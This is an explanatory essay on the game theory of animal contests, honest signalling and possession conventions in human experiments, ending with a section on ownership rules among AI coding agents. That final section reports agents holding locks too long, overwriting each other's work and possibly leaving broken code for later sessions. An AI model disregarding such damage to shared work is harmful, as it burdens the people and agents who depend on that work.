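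Let p be the frequency of contests in which bluff hides a difference in strength, and p′ the frequency of those in which it creates a false one. Detection then pays if

C/V < 1 + p/p′.

If both kinds of contest are equally common, C must be less than twice V. With V = 4 and C = 10, bluff would persist even though animals could evolve to detect it.

The exact limit depends on what a detector gets when it recognises a stronger opponent. Maynard Smith and Parker assume it gets nothing. If it stayed to display, as the bluffers in the table do, it would sometimes win, and the limit would rise from 2V to 3V. Under either assumption, detectable bluff is most likely to survive where fights are dangerous.

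### Displays that depend on body size

The model assumes that any animal can produce a convincing bluff, but some displays depend on the size of the body that produces them. A red deer stag's roar contains resonances, called formants, that are lower when the passage from the larynx to the mouth is longer. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues altered the formants in recorded roars to simulate callers of different sizes. Stags paid more attention to roars from larger-sounding rivals, roared back more, and lengthened their own vocal tracts further when they replied.

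A stag makes himself sound larger by pulling his larynx down towards his breastbone, which lengthens his vocal tract. Fallow bucks do the same and lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52%, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*. The larynx can go no further than the breastbone, which limits the exaggeration, so a large stag can still sound larger than a small one. *Roaring High and Low* reports that the formants of a fully extended vocal tract still indicate a Scottish stag's body size.

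Stags do not seem to respond to every feature of a roar. In *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)*, Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013) played roars at four pitches, from 70 to 160 Hz, to eight stags in London's Richmond Park. They expected higher roars to provoke stronger responses, because a high pitch might indicate a more motivated rival. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials and roared back in 30, but pitch made no clear difference to their responses. Eight stags are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, pitch is unrelated to body size in adult stags, so a stag that ignores it loses no information about a rival's size.

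### Costs that fall harder on the weak

How fast a stag roars depends on his stamina. A stag in poor condition can roar fast briefly, but *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* notes that this quickly exhausts him. A challenger must also exert himself to learn a rival's stamina. Dawkins and Guilford (1991) point out in *The corruption of honest signalling* that a stag defending females roars slowly at first and reveals his stamina only if the challenger also keeps roaring at a high rate, which may exhaust them both.

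Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, worked out when costs of this kind can keep a signal honest. His model has three conditions:

- Signalling more strongly lowers an animal's fitness if others' opinion of it stays the same.
- Being judged to be of higher quality raises its fitness.
- The cost of signalling slightly more, relative to the benefit of being judged slightly better, is lower for animals of higher quality.

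Under these conditions, a stable outcome exists in which better animals signal more strongly and others judge them correctly. Grafen also proved that any stable system in which better animals signal more strongly must meet these conditions.

He phrased the model in terms of females choosing mates. In one example, a male of quality q that signals at level a survives with probability q^a. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to the cube of the quality females think he has. The table shows what happens when two males signal honestly or copy each other's signals, in a population where the lowest quality is 0.2.

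| Male | Signal level | Chance of surviving | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.5, honest | 3.5 | 8.7% | 0.011 |
| Quality 0.5, copies the better male | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| Quality 0.8, honest | 6.9 | 21% | 0.109 |
| Quality 0.8, copies the worse male | 3.5 | 46% | 0.057 |

The weaker male would attract about four times as many mates by faking, but he would be less than a tenth as likely to survive to mate with them.

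Grafen took his results to confirm biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are wastefully costly. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept the model's logic but reject this interpretation. In the example, the weaker male stays honest because of the extra cost he would bear if he faked, not because of any cost he or anyone else already bears. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, cite later models in which cheating is costly but honest signalling costs nothing. A researcher who measures only the energy an honest display uses therefore cannot tell whether cost keeps it honest.

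Contests may not meet Grafen's third condition. A strong animal would probably win a fight anyway, so it may gain less than a weak one by convincing its rival that it is strong. To make up for this, the signal must reduce the strong animal's fitness much less than the weak one's.

Rapping on a defender's shell is both a signal and a physical effort for an attacking hermit crab. *Flexing the abdominals* calls these raps a "hybrid signal" because they advertise stamina and may also harm the defender. In *Weak rappers rock*, Edmonds and Briffa (2015) dampened the impact of the attackers' raps. The attackers rapped as many times as before but rocked the defender's shell more often, a less intense behaviour, apparently because they noticed that their raps were weak. The experiment shows that attackers monitor their own performance, but not how much harder rapping is for a weak crab than for a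 strong one.

### Badges and punishment

Other signals take almost nothing to produce. In many birds, patches of plumage called "badges of status" indicate rank, and a weak bird could presumably grow a larger patch. Such signals are conventional, which means they could in principle swap meanings. In Hurd's example, people could use a raised thumb as an insult and a raised middle finger to show approval.

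A false badge can still harm its bearer if others test it. Suppose weak animals gain an average of 1.2 in contests with each other and leave at once when they meet a strong one. A weak animal with a false badge gains 4 from other weak animals, because they give way, but strong animals attack it. If it loses 10 in each attack, it benefits from the badge only when fewer than about 22% of its opponents are strong. If it usually escapes with a loss of 1, that limit rises to about 74%. Punishment therefore deters bluffing only if bluffers cannot easily get away, and in Maynard Smith and Parker's model they always get away.

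Dawkins and Guilford cite studies of several bird species in which dominant birds attacked birds with high-status badges more than those with low-status badges. But attacks also have drawbacks for the attacker, so animals may leave many badges untested. Dawkins and Guilford add that badges do not seem to be especially reliable guides to dominance.

The best-known insect example is the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. More aggressive females have broken black markings on their faces, while less aggressive ones have a single mark or none. Researchers have altered these markings to make less aggressive wasps look more aggressive. According to *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, studies of the species suggest that social punishment might keep the markings reliable.

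*Benefits of insect colours* lists further studies in which facial markings predicted which females became dominant. However, *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) describes how status signals in this species vary from place to place, so a result from one population may not hold in another.

The pattern also fails in males of a related species, *Polistes simillimus*. De Souza, Mourão Júnior and colleagues (2014), in *Sexy Faces in a Male Paper Wasp*, found no association between dominance and black facial colouring, yellow abdominal spots or body size. Females more often chose males with more black on the face and larger spots, so a conspicuous marking may be unrelated to fighting.

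### Strength and intention

An animal might also signal how long or how hard it is willing to fight. Such a signal is harder to trust because intentions, unlike size, can change at any moment.

In a war of attrition, an animal benefits from hiding how long it will persist. Suppose the contested resource is worth 4 and an animal reveals that it will leave once its losses reach 3. Its opponent can then win by staying slightly longer, for a net gain of about 1. If the animal instead convinced its opponent that it would stay until it had lost 5, the opponent should leave at once. Every animal would therefore claim a limit of 5, and opponents would have no reason to believe the claim. Hurd compares revealing a limit to announcing a maximum bid at an auction, which lets a rival win by offering slightly more. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore expected animals to display at a constant intensity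 that does not reveal when they will quit.

Birds' threat displays partly fit this expectation. Hurd describes a 1979 analysis by Peter Caryl, who found that birds rarely followed a threat with an attack more than half the time. The same display could predict an attack and a retreat equally well. Reviews in the early 2000s concluded that threats predict aggression consistently but weakly. Leimar and McNamara add that more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats, so these displays seem to carry some information about motivation.

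### Threats within striking range

In 1985, Magnus Enquist showed how signals of motivation could be reliable. An animal with little motivation to fight may deter some opponents by signalling high motivation, but a highly motivated opponent may attack it. Honest signalling is the better choice if the harm from such an attack outweighs the benefit of bluffing.

The danger of being attacked deters bluffing only if the opponent is close enough to strike before the bluffer can escape. The biologist Szabolcs Számadó calls this danger "proximity risk". A threat made from across a clearing is therefore less believable than the same threat made at close range.

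Some animals bluff despite the risk. Arthropods that have just moulted wave their large claws at opponents, although the soft claws are useless as weapons and an attack could easily damage them. Hurd mentions Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model of such threats in mantis shrimp, in which bluffers and honest signallers coexist.

Threats can work even when neither side attacks. Matheson, Turchen and colleagues (2025), in *Buzzing boundaries*, staged 18 contests between newly hatched warty birch caterpillars, which are at most 2 mm long and defend the tips of leaves by vibrating. Residents produced 1.6 signals per minute when alone, 6.9 when an intruder was on the leaf and 24.4 when the intruder entered the territory. Most confrontations (71%) ended with the resident in control, and no caterpillar bit or pushed another. In eight trials, the resident dropped off the leaf on a silk thread when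 the intruder touched it, and five of those intruders then wandered away. An intruder that can settle on another leaf may have little reason to test whether the resident would fight.

### How much bluff a signal can carry

A signal can remain useful even when many of those who give it are bluffing. Suppose that an animal meets an opponent that signals strength. If it retreats, it gets 0. If it attacks, it gains V from a bluffer, which flees, but loses C to an opponent that really is strong. Attacking pays only if the proportion of bluffers exceeds

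C/(V + C).

If the resource is worth V = 4 and fighting a strong opponent does C = 10 in harm, an animal should respect a signal of strength unless more than 71% of those using the signal are bluffing. But if the animal can test its opponent with a brief challenge that does only 1 in harm when the opponent is strong, testing is worthwhile once more than 20% are bluffing.

Dawkins and Guilford expect cheats to persist but remain uncommon, because testing wastes effort when cheats are rare and becomes worthwhile when they spread. Testing should also be more common when more is at stake. If V rises from 4 to 10, the limit for a full attack falls from 71% to 50%. Dawkins and Guilford cite a 1975 study by Rohwer in which birds were less likely to respect badges when food was clumped, and so presumably more worth fighting over, than when it was scattered.

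Theorists disagree about how honest a stable signal has to be. Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, argue that it need only be honest on average. Számadó and colleagues say it need not be honest even on average, which agrees with the 71% in the example. Hurd compares receivers to people in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit and shops treat every $20 bill as worth $19. People still accept the bills, and nobody who knows the odds is really deceived.

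## Possession conventions in human experiments

People usually leave alone what others already hold. In everyday life, this is weak evidence that ownership rules arise spontaneously, because courts, police and upbringing all favour the possessor. Experimenters have therefore had people play games with no laws or stated rules about ownership, to see whether they settle on "first come, first served".

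### First arrivals in a virtual world

DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, built a virtual environment in which ten participants controlled avatars that could fight and forage for food. Participants could convert the food they gathered to cash. The food was spread evenly in one condition and in patches in the other.

DeScioli and Wilson found that when food was patchy, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. When food was uniform, costly fights were rare and they found no ownership convention.

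A difference in V can explain the contrast. Suppose an avatar could gain 5 by winning. If there is plenty of food nearby, an avatar that walks away soon gains nearly as much elsewhere, so V might be only 0.5. If the next free patch is far away, V might be 4. With C = 10, players who ignored who came first would escalate 5% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, so fights would break out in 0.25% and 16% of encounters. A rule about who gives way would therefore prevent very few fights where food is uniform.

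Participants' own movements determined who arrived first, so skilled players might both reach patches sooner and fight better. A habit carried over from everyday life should have appeared in both conditions, so the results from the uniform condition seem to be evidence against that explanation. But there were so few costly fights that such a habit could have settled few disputes.

### Possession against a colour label

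Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, controlled how players became owners. Their 474 participants, mostly students at a university in Rome, played in groups of six for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer paired them again, and each pair contested 50 tokens, worth €1. The instructions never mentioned property, owners or intruders, and called the two actions "A" and "B".

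If both players escalated, each lost 25 tokens. If only one did, that player got 50 and the other got nothing. If neither did, each got 15. As Fabbri and colleagues explain, this is a hawk-dove game with V = 50 and C = 100, except that sharing costs each player 10 tokens. Players who ignore their roles should escalate 58% of the time and average about 6 tokens. If everyone followed the same rule, either bourgeois or anti-bourgeois, they would average 25.

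The experiment had five versions. The table gives approximate rates of escalation, calculated from the regression estimates of Fabbri and colleagues.

| Version | What happened before each contest | Owner escalates | Intruder escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Both moved sliders on a screen for a minute, and the better performer received the tokens | 73% | 32% |
| Treasure trove | Both searched 25 squares for a code, and the first to register it received the tokens | 67% | 42% |
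| Master red | Both did the same search, but the winner received only a colour label | 61% | 31% |
| Gift | The computer gave one player the tokens at random | 57% | 36% |
| Lucky red | The computer labelled one player red and the other blue at random | 54% | 52% |

Nobody held the tokens in the two colour versions. In "master red", the "owner" was the player who won the search. In "lucky red", the "owner" was the player with the colour that had more often taken the tokens from a yielding opponent in the group's first ten rounds.

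Randomly assigned colours made almost no difference, as players of both colours escalated nearly as often as expected of players who ignore labels. Only one of the 15 groups showed a clear colour rule. Possession did lead owners and intruders to behave differently, always in the owner's favour. Fabbri and colleagues report that it never led to the anti-bourgeois convention, in which owners give way to intruders, although some owners did give way to an intruder that escalated in individual encounters.

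Even in the strongest version of the convention, where owners had worked for the tokens, intruders still attacked about a third of the time. If the two players' choices were independent, about 23% of encounters would end in a fight, compared with 34% among players who ignore roles. The average payoff would be about 12 tokens, less than half of what full respect for owners would yield.

Possession also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Players coordinated on the owner rule significantly more often in "master red", where winners had earned a colour but held nothing, than in "gift", where owners held tokens they had not earned. Winning a task seems to matter at least as much as holding the tokens. Fabbri and colleagues link the labour result to John Locke's theory that people have a claim to what their work produces. Alternatively, players may have expected someone who had just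 beaten them at one task to be more determined in the next.

People also tend to value a thing more once they have it, which economists call the endowment effect. Gintis argued in 2007 that this makes owners fight harder than intruders. If participants minded losing tokens they held more than failing to gain them, V was higher for owners even though the tokens were worth the same amount of cash. Possession would then not be a pure uncorrelated asymmetry, and the preference for owners could be explained without an arbitrary convention.

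The experiment could not test Grafen's objection that respect for owners makes intruders desperate, because intruders faced the same payoffs however many earlier rounds they had lost.

### Signals that tell players what to do

The colour labels may have failed partly because neither red nor blue indicates who should give way. In other experiments, players receive advice before each round to claim the resource or to yield. The experimenter announces how often each combination of advice will occur, and players are free to ignore the advice they receive. The advice forms a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following it whenever the other does.

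Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, used a game of chicken in which both players get 0 if both claim and 7 if both yield. If only one claims, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. Without advice, players in the mixed equilibrium would average 5.4. The table shows the four kinds of advice the researchers tested.

| Advice | Both told to claim | Only one told to claim | Both told to yield | Average payoff if both obey | Best to obey if the other does? |
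|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | Yes |
| Good | 0% | 67% | 33% | 6.33 | Yes |
| Bad | 20% | 80% | 0% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Very good | 0% | 20% | 80% | 6.8 | No |

Participants followed the "Nash" and "good" advice more often than the other two kinds. The "very good" advice gives players a reason to ignore it. A player told to yield knows there is an eight in nine chance that the opponent was told the same, so claiming earns 8 on average and yielding about 6.6. Players have no such reason to ignore the "bad" advice, but everyone would do better if nobody had any advice.

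Participants usually followed advice only if obeying was in their own interest and the advice improved on what they could expect without it, so they were not simply trying to please the experimenter. The ownership rule works like the "Nash" advice, in which exactly one player claims each time, and it meets both conditions whenever V is less than C.

None of these experiments achieved complete obedience. Cason and Sharma (2007) found in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* that participants in a similar game were reluctant to follow some of the advice, although Duffy and Feltovich put the overall rate of compliance at about 80%. When Cason and Sharma replaced the opponents with robots that always obeyed, participants followed the advice, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Their earlier reluctance therefore came from a lack of confidence that a human opponent would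 obey, not from concern about a fair division. Possession may coordinate people better than a random colour because each player can guess what the other expects.

Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, tested the two kinds of advice separately. Each of the 96 participants played 20 rounds. If both players claimed, each got 2 points, and if both yielded, each got 14. If only one claimed, that player got 17 and the other got 11. Subtracting 11 from every payoff gives a hawk-dove game with V = 6 and C = 24, so players without advice should claim 25% of the time.

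| Advice | Obeyed when told to claim | Obeyed when told to yield | Obeyed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one player told to claim | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| Both told to yield in a third of rounds | 65% | 75% | 72% |

Participants obeyed advice to yield more often than advice to claim. This is easy to explain in the first version, where a player who wrongly claims loses 9 points and one who wrongly yields loses only 3. In the second version, either mistake loses 3 points on average. Bone and colleagues suggest that yielding seemed less risky and that some players hoped both would yield.

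Yielding when advised to is also weak evidence that players followed the advice, because players who ignored it should yield 75% of the time anyway. Claiming when advised to is stronger evidence, since players did so in well over 60% of cases, compared with an expected 25% without advice. But Bone and colleagues had no group that played without advice, so the 25% is a theoretical rate, not a measured one.

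Partial obedience may not reduce fighting. In the first version, a fight occurs when one player obeys advice to claim and the other disobeys advice to yield. If these choices were independent, that would happen in about 8.5% of encounters. If players instead ignored the advice and each claimed 25% of the time, they would fight in only 6.25% of encounters. Their average payoff would be 13.25 points, compared with about 13 for the participants and 14 under full obedience. When fighting is so harmful that people rarely risk it, a signal that encourages one side to claim can increase fighting and lower the average payoff unless the other side almost always yields.

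### When taking costs nothing

An intruder in the hawk-dove game risks a fight. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) removed that risk in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*. Their participants could specialise in producing different goods and exchange them, but could also take each other's goods at no cost.

Respect for property emerged in some cases, when participants formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that ending theft would benefit everyone, and then showed by their actions that they meant it. Some versions of the experiment offered private means of protection, but these tended to make outcomes worse.

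Talk was clearly important. At a public demonstration of the experiment, according to Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010), players took each other's items while using a chat room to tease and scold one another into playing fair. Economist Writing Every Day's *Social norms are necessary but not sufficient* reproduces a chat from a similar experiment. One player proposes that they each make one colour of good and split the results. The other replies that they had been doing this until the first player "started stealing". The instructions did not use the word "stealing", so the players supplied the moral idea themselves.

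Participants can nevertheless invent rules that they are unlikely to have learned at home. In *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, Kimbrough (2010) used software agents to predict what people would do. The agents followed simple rules of reciprocity and trial and error, and Kimbrough had tuned them to match human behaviour when property was secure. Their behaviour no longer matched people's once participants could steal freely. In five of six sessions, people developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which they traded by taking each other's goods. When Kimbrough made this convention available to the agents, they adopted it too.

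People may also move from taking to giving when owners can fight back. Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, let participants give resources away, try to take them, or resist an attempt at a cost to both sides. Participants' supplies rose and fell at different times. Many began by taking but shifted over time to giving to each other voluntarily, which the instructions had not suggested.

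These arrangements differ from the bourgeois strategy. When a thief loses nothing by stealing and the owner cannot retaliate, the thief has no immediate reason to hold back, so respect for possession depends on what the two can gain from each other later. This is closer to the mutual restraint Hume described, and it is a poor model for a single contest between strangers, who have no future trade to protect.

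### Children and chimpanzees

Children respect possession before they could know much about property law. Fabbri and colleagues cite experiments in which young children fought to keep what they had and recognised that others possessed things. Gintis, quoted in Bet On It's *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property*, writes that children recognise others' property rights based on incumbency, long before they learn about money or markets.

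Fabbri and colleagues think these findings point to a partly innate disposition. Bart Wilson, who worked on several of the experiments above, argues the opposite in *Primacy of property or the subordination of property rights* (2022). He writes that no child is born knowing what "not yours" means, and that all children have to learn from their elders how not to acquire the things they want. Communities may also teach different rules about what belongs to whom. A disposition that appears at an early age could still be learned, since adults start telling children whose toy is whose almost as soon as they can grab one.

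Comparisons with other primates depend on what counts as ownership. Tibble and Carvalho (2018), in *Rethinking the evolution of property and possession*, define possession as a claim that others respect only while the individual physically controls the object, and property as a claim that holds without such control. A child who leaves a toy on the floor and expects to find it there relies on property. The bourgeois rule requires only possession, as long as the owner stays with the resource.

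Individual property is rare in most nonhuman primates, according to *The Evolution of Property* by the CEBUS lab, a primate research group. The lab's researchers found that chimpanzees barter well with a human experimenter and respond appropriately to the value of the objects. Chimpanzees also bartered with each other, but stopped as soon as the experimenter no longer controlled the exchange. The researchers suggest that anything beyond possession may be hard for chimpanzees because of the risks involved.

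This problem resembles the one people faced in the costless-theft experiments, which some solved without outside control. But those people could talk, make promises and complain, so the comparison does not show that humans have a special instinct for property. The comparison also concerns trade, and a chimpanzee that will not hand over an object first may still respect what another is holding.

### Rules that participants bring with them

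Possession among the students in Rome always worked in the owner's favour. If the convention had arisen in the laboratory, different groups should sometimes have reached opposite rules, as Foley and colleagues' simulated learners did when they visited each other at random. This suggests that the students arrived with a shared expectation, or that holding the tokens changed how much they wanted them. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that possession may be "culturally loaded" and that their design cannot separate nature from nurture.

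People have far fewer prior associations with a random colour, but it hardly helped players coordinate. The experiment lasted only 30 rounds and colours changed from round to round, so a colour rule might still emerge if players had longer to learn it. The experiment is better evidence that people use a rule they already know than that they can build one from an arbitrary cue. Mutual taking is more convincing evidence that people can invent a rule, although it depended on trade.

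Experimenters can separate the habits people bring to an experiment from those they form in it by giving participants different histories within the experiment. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (2008), Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed participants in three virtual villages that had to trade over long distances to obtain one of the goods, and varied the participants' earlier experience of property rights. Those with a history of unenforced rights were worse at building the personal relationships that specialisation and long-distance trade required. Upbringing cannot explain the difference, because the experimenters controlled that history.

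Reforms outside the laboratory can have a similar effect over a much longer period. Fabbri et al. (2024) studied a land reform that a public lottery assigned to 294 villages in 2010–2011, while 282 others kept their customary rights. About ten years later, the researchers visited 32 of these villages and ran an anonymous game in which people could take from another participant. Because the reform was assigned by lottery, villages with more respect for property could not have chosen it, so a difference in taking between the two groups would be evidence that formal rights shape the norms people bring to such games.

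Comparing societies is less conclusive but can show how far a norm extends. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* describes a game in which Hadza people in Tanzania could give tokens to a campmate, take some away or do neither. They took in about 43% of decisions and gave in about 31%. Fabbri and colleagues cite similar games elsewhere in which participants respected others' holdings to some extent even though the owner could not respond. The Hadza results suggest that respect for an initial allocation can be limited when nobody has worked for the tokens and the owner cannot defend them. But redistribution within a camp may follow different norms from a contest between strangers.

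A more direct test of the hawk-dove model would first train half of the groups against opponents programmed to play the anti-bourgeois strategy, and half against opponents programmed to play the bourgeois one. The members of each group would then play each other, with possession assigned at random and the payoffs unchanged. If respect for owners is purely a convention, each group should keep the strategy it learned, because neither yields a higher payoff. If the groups trained on the anti-bourgeois strategy drift back to respecting owners, their earlier expectations or their attachment to what they hold must be leading them to favour owners.

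## Ownership rules among AI agents

AI agents, language models that act through software tools, can also interfere with each other. Two agents may edit the same file, start the same task or need the same computer. If both go ahead, one may overwrite the other's work, or both may have to start again.

For a possession rule to prevent this, agents must be able to see who claimed the resource first, and V must be less than C. An agent has no offspring, so V and C depend on what its training and instructions lead it to pursue. Suppose an agent earns 4 points for finishing a job on a particular machine. It earns nothing if it retreats or if it clashes with the owner and loses, so C is zero and it always gains by trying, like Grafen's desperate intruders.

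Unlike nature, a designer can change these payoffs deliberately. If a retreating agent could earn 3 points on another machine, but the loser of a clash had no time left to do so, V would be 1 and C would be 3, so retreating would be better. The designer could also deduct points for damage from a clash.

In the simplest case, an intruder that would lose more than it gains by fighting should retreat even if it never becomes an owner. But an agent that expects to own something later has more to lose from a clash. "First come, first served" does not guarantee every agent a turn as owner, because an agent with a faster connection might always arrive first. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that informal norms about access to shared resources can create hidden hierarchies among agents.

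### How software handles claims

The simplest software claim is a lock, which lets one program use a resource while the others wait. Taking a lock has to be atomic, meaning that if two programs try at once, exactly one succeeds. In course slides from UT Austin, each agent takes a lock by trying to create a directory for the task it wants. The operating system won't create the same directory twice, so the second agent's attempt fails. If agents check whether their attempts succeeded, they avoid the mistake of both concluding that they were first, which causes fights under an ownership rule.

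If an agent crashes while holding a lock, the other agents may wait forever. A lease avoids this by expiring after a fixed time unless its holder renews it. But a slow agent may still be working when its lease expires and another agent takes over, so both act as the owner. Programmers can prevent this by numbering the leases and making the resource reject changes that carry an old number.

A first-come queue serves requests in order of arrival, so an agent that gives way gets its turn later. Software can also avoid locks by letting every agent read freely but rejecting an agent's change if another agent has altered the data since the first one read it. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency control.

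| Type of claim | What the software enforces | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim file for a task | Only one agent can register the claim | Working only on tasks it has claimed, and deleting the file afterwards |
| Lock | Nobody else can take the lock | Releasing it promptly, and not using the resource without it |
| Numbered lease | The claim expires, and the resource rejects late changes | Renewing in time |
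| First-come queue | The order of service | Not joining several times under different names |
| Optimistic concurrency control | Changes based on old data fail | Moving to other work instead of trying again |

A bourgeois owner keeps intruders away by being ready to fight. When software blocks an intruder completely, the owner does not have to defend anything, and the claim holds even if V exceeds C. This is more like a property right that the police enforce than a convention. Agents still have a choice about the behaviour in the right-hand column, where a claim works only if they have reason to respect it and manage to do so.

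### Coding agents that claim their own tasks

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program over two weeks. The agents ran on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and had no leader. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder managed by git, a system that tracks changes to code. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. An agent deleted its file when it finished the task.

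These claims covered tasks, not the code that the tasks affected. Agents often made conflicting changes to the same code but were usually able to reconcile them.

Claiming worked well while the program still failed hundreds of separate tests, because an agent that gave way could work on another test. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was effectively one task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Respecting a single claim would have prevented this but left 15 agents idle. Carlini instead had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files among the rest and had little reason to compete, as in a wood with plenty of sunny patches.

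Agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, had more trouble with locks. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, which they were supposed to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or never released it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have. If waiting for the lock was the only cause of the slowdown, each agent must have held it for a third to a half of its working time.

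Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more detailed instructions did not help. Optimistic concurrency control reduced the waiting, but agents remained confused and chose small, safe changes over difficult tasks. Cursor eventually stopped letting agents choose their own work. Planning agents now create the tasks, and each worker completes one in its own copy of the code. The system allows some overlap between workers because preventing all of it would slow them all down.

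Dividing the work in advance can also result in few conflicts. In the software project Bernstein, ten agents each received a separate copy of the project's code and instructions on which files to change. Combining their work produced only three conflicts.

These projects don't show whether agents would respect a rival's claim, because the agents on each project were working towards the same goal and had no reason to want a particular task for themselves. Cursor's difficulties show that agents can fail to follow a rule even when they gain nothing by breaking it. The projects used models from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may handle locks better.

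Agents have also invented their own ways to claim resources. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes agents that shared a space without an administrator and used markers such as "HOLD" and "owner" to manage resources. The agents followed their shared conventions in many cases but sometimes overwrote each other's work, and nobody has measured how often they complied.

### Agreeing on a convention

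Choosing between the owner rule and the intruder rule is like choosing between two names for the same thing. Either rule prevents a fight if both agents follow it, but agents that follow different rules may fight. Researchers have studied how language models solve this kind of problem in the naming game, where two agents gain points if they choose the same name and lose points if they don't.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game in groups of 24 agents, using four models from Meta and Anthropic. They paired agents at random, gave each a record of its last five interactions, and did not tell the agents that they belonged to a larger group. Every group still came to use a single name, usually within 15 rounds, and so did groups of up to 200.

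Some names won more often than others, even when agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the names Q and M, agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. Agents with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage, which grew as agents copied whatever had worked. A group might likewise come to favour one ownership rule even if no agent preferred it at first.

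After a group had settled on a name, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival name. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and found that two never formed a convention. In two others, no minority that the researchers tried could overturn the convention.

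Agents may also settle on different conventions in different parts of a network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, connected each of 16 agents to three neighbours and ran 432 simulations with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In networks without tight clusters, agents that remembered two interactions eventually chose the same name as their neighbours 99.6% of the time, compared with 85% for those that remembered ten. Clustered networks kept more rival names, and agents that linked different clusters matched their neighbours less often. If one cluster's rule favoured owners and another's favoured intruders, agents from the two clusters would fight whenever the owner came from the first.

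In these experiments, agents chose names from a list and did not compete for resources. Agents in a contest would first have to notice that ownership could settle it. In the experiment in Rome, people rarely noticed that a cue could serve this purpose when it was a random colour.

Other experiments involve resources that agents can share. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a common stock and voted on a norm for its use. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a divisible resource. They cooperated over several rounds when the prompt explained how they could all benefit. Neither experiment tests whether an agent will leave an indivisible resource to its owner.

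### When both contestants are copies

Developers can run many copies of one model, and copies that reason alike may make the same choice. That helps when two copies need to choose the same action, but not when one must act and the other must give way.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves. The models could not communicate, but each knew that its opponent was a copy. A score of 1 meant the best possible combined payoff, 0 the payoff in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike, and −1 the worst possible outcome.

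Copies of the same model generally did well in games that rewarded matching. In a game that rewarded choosing different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5. Most of the smaller models scored near zero in chicken, in which two drivers crash if neither yields. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two larger commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86 in both games.

Copies can score high in chicken without taking different roles, since in some versions the combined payoff is highest when both yield. In the other game, they had to take different roles to score high. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a tie-breaker, but they queried the copies as "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the successful models may have used these numbers to choose roles.

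Possession would distinguish copies more clearly. Two copies that choose alike in the same position will either both escalate or both give way. If one is the owner, an ownership rule leads them to different actions. Such a rule could be especially useful to copies, as long as the software reliably identifies the owner to them.

Copies can also crowd a resource that has room for only some of them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language models in games of this kind coordinated no better than people or simple programs. Earlier work on such games found that groups do better when their members use different strategies. According to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), whether more sophisticated agents help or hurt the group depends on the capacity per agent.

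### Agents with little stake in the future

An animal injured in a fight lives with the injury for the rest of its life, whereas a coding agent may finish its task and shut down before anyone discovers the damage it has done. Each session in Carlini's experiment started in a fresh environment, so a later session had to deal with any abandoned claim or broken code. If an agent's goals cover only its own task, these losses do not count towards C.

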